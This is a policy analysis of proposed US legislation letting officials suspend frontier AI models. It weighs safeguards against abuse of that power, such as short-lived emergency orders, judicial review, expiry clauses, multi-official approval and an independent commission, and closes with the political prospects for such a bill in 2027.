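Requiring officials to publish their reasons makes it easier to notice when they treat similar companies differently. But officials can defeat the requirement by using standard phrases or putting the real explanation in a classified appendix. The draft already requires companies to describe and justify each redaction and to keep the redacted text for at least five years. Congress could impose the same rule on officials and let a judge read the text they redact.

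### Faster court review

Because a lawsuit can outlast a training run, Congress could put the burden on the government by making each emergency order expire unless a judge confirmed it. In ordinary civil cases, a restraining order issued without notice to the other side normally lasts no more than 14 days. The same limit on an AI order would give the government two weeks to show a judge its evidence. Closed hearings could protect secrets, and a lawyer with a security clearance could argue for the developer.

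This would work best for emergency orders, which officials issue before anyone has tested their reasons. It would be harder to apply to Amodei's capability thresholds, because a judge might have to decide within days whether a model's safeguards matched its abilities. Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid disputes over such judgements. A judge could still check whether the agency had applied the same test to everyone.

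### Expiry and votes in Congress

The disclosure rules in the draft Great American AI Act would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. Because developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks, the main duty might apply for only two years. An early expiry date lets Congress correct mistakes in a fast-moving field, but it also lets a president end the public reporting by vetoing its renewal. Any power to stop models should therefore expire at the same time as the limits on it.

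Legislatures can come to renew an expiring power routinely. Congress created the foreign surveillance power known as Section 702 in 2008 with an expiry date, and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. An expiry date on each order is stricter, because officials must keep justifying a particular decision. They could evade it by issuing a new order on the same facts, so the law would have to require new evidence.

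Congress could also require its own vote by granting the power for a short period and requiring a new law to extend it. It would need this time limit because it can no longer cancel an executive decision without giving the president a chance to veto. The president would then need majorities in both chambers for an extension, although a loyal majority might approve anything. Congress would be wise to vote on a type of model or a general pause, since extending an order against one named company could look like punishment by statute, which the Constitution forbids.

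### When several people must agree

The Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult two other officials but not to get their consent, so the Secretary could issue the order even if both objected. If the law required both to sign, the president could still dismiss all three.

Officials' independence matters more than the number of signatures required. Suppose each of three officials would agree to an abusive order 30% of the time. If they decide independently, all three will agree only 2.7% of the time. If they all do what the president wants, all three will still agree 30% of the time.

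Requiring extra signatures also makes it harder to stop a real danger. If each official recognizes a danger 90% of the time, three officials judging independently will all agree to act only 73% of the time. A sensible compromise would let one official order a short halt but require others to agree to extend it.

Congress cannot add its own leaders to the list of approvers. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not give executive power to an official whom it can remove. Judges can take part more easily. Since 1978, a special court has reviewed government applications for foreign intelligence wiretaps inside the United States. A similar court could approve extensions of an AI order, but it would need its own technical advisers, because it might approve nearly everything if it heard only from the government.

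### An independent commission

A commission could combine several of these limits. Congress might create five seats with staggered five-year terms, allow no more than three members from one party, and require three votes to stop a model. One term would end each year, so a president who could not dismiss anyone would normally need three years to appoint a majority.

A president who can dismiss members at will could break up that majority in a day, and the threat alone might change a vote about a politically important company. That power puts the commission under executive control, whatever its founding law calls it.

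In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld a law that lets the president remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Court narrowed that precedent in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), ruling that Congress could not give similar protection to the single director of a powerful agency.

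Trump challenged the remaining limits on removal in March 2025, when he dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, including Rebecca Slaughter, without citing any of the three grounds. A trial judge ordered Slaughter's reinstatement. In September 2025 the Supreme Court suspended that order by six votes to three and agreed to hear the case, *Trump v. Slaughter*. At the argument in December, most of the justices seemed inclined to side with the president. Until the final ruling is confirmed, it is safest to plan for both outcomes.

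If the Court ruled for Trump on the broad ground he sought, a promise of independence in an AI statute would probably be unenforceable. The commission would make rules, investigate companies and issue orders, all of which Trump's lawyers describe as executive power. A new AI regulator would also have trouble claiming a distinct history like the Federal Reserve's, which the Court cited, along with the Fed's unique structure, when it set the Fed apart in 2025.

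Even if the old protection survived, a president would have other ways to influence the commission. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to send major rules to the White House for review and to follow the president's and attorney general's interpretation of the law. Presidents can also leave seats empty.

Some safeguards would work even if the president could dismiss commissioners at will. The Senate would still have to confirm replacements, and the law on temporary appointments does not let a president fill seats on most such commissions with acting members. A rule that the commission cannot act without three members would therefore stop a president from dismissing all but one loyal commissioner and governing through that person.

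If developers needed the commission's approval to train, dismissing all its members would halt every private training run. If developers could train unless the commission objected, the dismissals would leave it unable to stop them. Trump's dismissal of a National Labor Relations Board member in January 2025 similarly left that board unable to decide cases for most of the year.

The second default seems to protect better against a self-coup, because a president could not halt all private competitors by emptying the commission. But it protects less well against a dangerous run. Congress could reduce that weakness by letting a court hear urgent requests to stop a run while the commission lacks a quorum.

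None of the three House bills relies on such a commission. In the Great American AI Act draft, the Commerce Secretary appoints the center's director, and the appointment clause sets no fixed term. Amodei asks for a "qualified agency", which could be independent or part of a department. The danger in his proposal depends largely on which kind Congress chose.

### A suspension that looks like punishment

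The FRONTIER Act is the most developed bill that would let an official stop a model. It relies on audits and an emergency power instead of requiring a permit for every run, so the official would refuse approval by suspending the model.

Suppose a licensed auditor finds a developer's precautions adequate. Two months later, the developer finishes a new model and starts using it in research. The developer's chief executive then criticizes the president, and a week later the Commerce Secretary suspends the model, citing an imminent risk of a catastrophic cyberattack. A rival with a similar model receives no order. Suppose also that the final law keeps the June draft's definitions and audit rules, and that developers can bring an ordinary federal lawsuit.

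The developer would first compare the order with the definition of catastrophic risk. The June draft counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight and could cause harm above the threshold. A statement that the model is good at hacking would not be enough, and the Secretary would also need evidence that the danger was imminent.

The developer's best evidence could come from the auditor. Under the June draft, an auditor who concludes that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid must tell the center within seven days. The developer then has seven days to respond, with the auditor's signed opinion on whether its planned fixes are adequate. If the auditor had sent no warning, the developer could ask why the Secretary saw an imminent danger that the auditor did not, though the Secretary might answer that the evidence was classified.

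The developer would then ask a judge to suspend the order, arguing that it was arbitrary and that it punished protected speech. The treatment of the rival would help its case, but the rival's audit report would be confidential, so the judge would have to order the government to produce it.

Proving the motive could take much longer. Courts reviewing an agency's decision normally look only at the official record and require strong evidence of bad faith before looking further. In 2019, 15 months after the Commerce Department decided to add a citizenship question to the census, the Supreme Court rejected the department's explanation because the evidence showed that the explanation was contrived.

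Suppose the suspended model would have doubled the developer's research speed. If a judge lifted the order after 17 days, as quickly as Anthropic won its first injunction against the Pentagon, the developer would lose about eight days of progress. If the order lasted 15 months, it would lose about seven and a half months.

The auditor might also come under pressure. The Secretary appoints the center's director, who can revoke an auditor's licence for several reasons, including that models the auditor approved failed to achieve acceptable safety. An auditor that contradicted the Secretary could therefore risk its business. Letting auditors challenge a revocation in court, and keep working until a judge ruled, would make their evidence more reliable.

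### Objections to an approval law

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. He means that established companies would shape the rules to keep competitors out. The plan applies only to companies at or near the frontier, and the Great American AI Act draft reserves its heaviest duties for large developers, so most start-ups would escape them. But Khan warns that mandatory audits and evaluations could impose costs on a start-up just as it reached the frontier. Sacks's objection is therefore strongest against a system that makes newcomers pay for expensive tests that incumbents helped design.

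A well-funded agency would depend less on the companies for its methods. IFP, a think tank, recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The draft would also let the center collect fees from large developers.

The Cato Institute favours light-touch rules, and its scholars often cite the early internet as a technology that flourished without permission from regulators. Their approach has an advantage here, since officials cannot abuse an approval power they do not have. But the executive can already restrict AI models without a new statute, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's in June, without a published standard or hearing. A narrow statute could leave officials with less discretion than they have now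 if it also barred them from using export controls to get around it.

Lifland supports a government power to block training, despite what he calls "many huge problems" with it, because he trusts companies even less. But he would rather pause AI research and seek an agreement with China. Failing that, he would limit the computing power companies may use for AI research rather than use Amodei's capability thresholds.

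The choice between those two methods also affects how easily a president could favour certain companies. Outsiders can check a numerical limit on computing fairly easily, while a capability threshold requires officials to judge both a model's abilities and its safeguards. Amodei prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its model safer, whereas a computing limit slows careful and careless companies alike. A single computing limit for all companies would be harder to abuse, as long as officials could not grant exemptions.

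Amodei would also keep a check outside the executive by leaving companies liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they complied with the new law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but warns that liability is not enough on its own. Courts can compensate people after an accident, but may be unable to do so after a catastrophe or a self-coup.

### What the Congress of 2027 could pass

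Any bill the present Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. LegiScan's bill tracker, *US HB9925*, lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their own testing bill.

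Democrats will control both chambers from January. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation and that some senators want a special committee on AI. Thune will no longer be majority leader and Cruz will no longer be a committee chair, the posts that gave them control over the Senate talks. Democrats will still need some Republican votes to overcome a filibuster.

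Any bill also needs President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. His June order rejected mandatory licensing, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Trump might find the FRONTIER Act easier to accept because it has Republican sponsors and gives the emergency power to his Commerce Secretary. He would have more reason to resist an independent commission or automatic court review. The bill most likely to become law could therefore give his administration a new power with few limits.

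Democrats could attach those limits to a bill the president needs, such as the annual defence bill. They could also refuse to grant any emergency power without a short expiry date. Both tactics would require them to prefer no new power to a poorly limited one, which will be difficult if a serious AI incident happens during the negotiations.

Another bargaining point is whether federal law should override state AI laws. The Great American AI Act draft would override some of them for three years, as the title of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) indicates. Amodei wants federal law to mainly set a minimum that states can exceed. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as the company's own proposal. Khan adds that Congress could create a period when neither system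 works if it displaces state laws before federal testing methods exist.

Keeping states involved would also make it harder for a president to protect a favoured developer. The draft lets state attorneys general receive incident reports and sue companies that break the disclosure rules. But if the US attorney general sues over the same violations, the state's case must stop while the federal one continues. A US attorney general who wanted to shield the developer could file a weak case and let it drag on, so Congress would need to let a judge restart the state's case if the federal one stalled.
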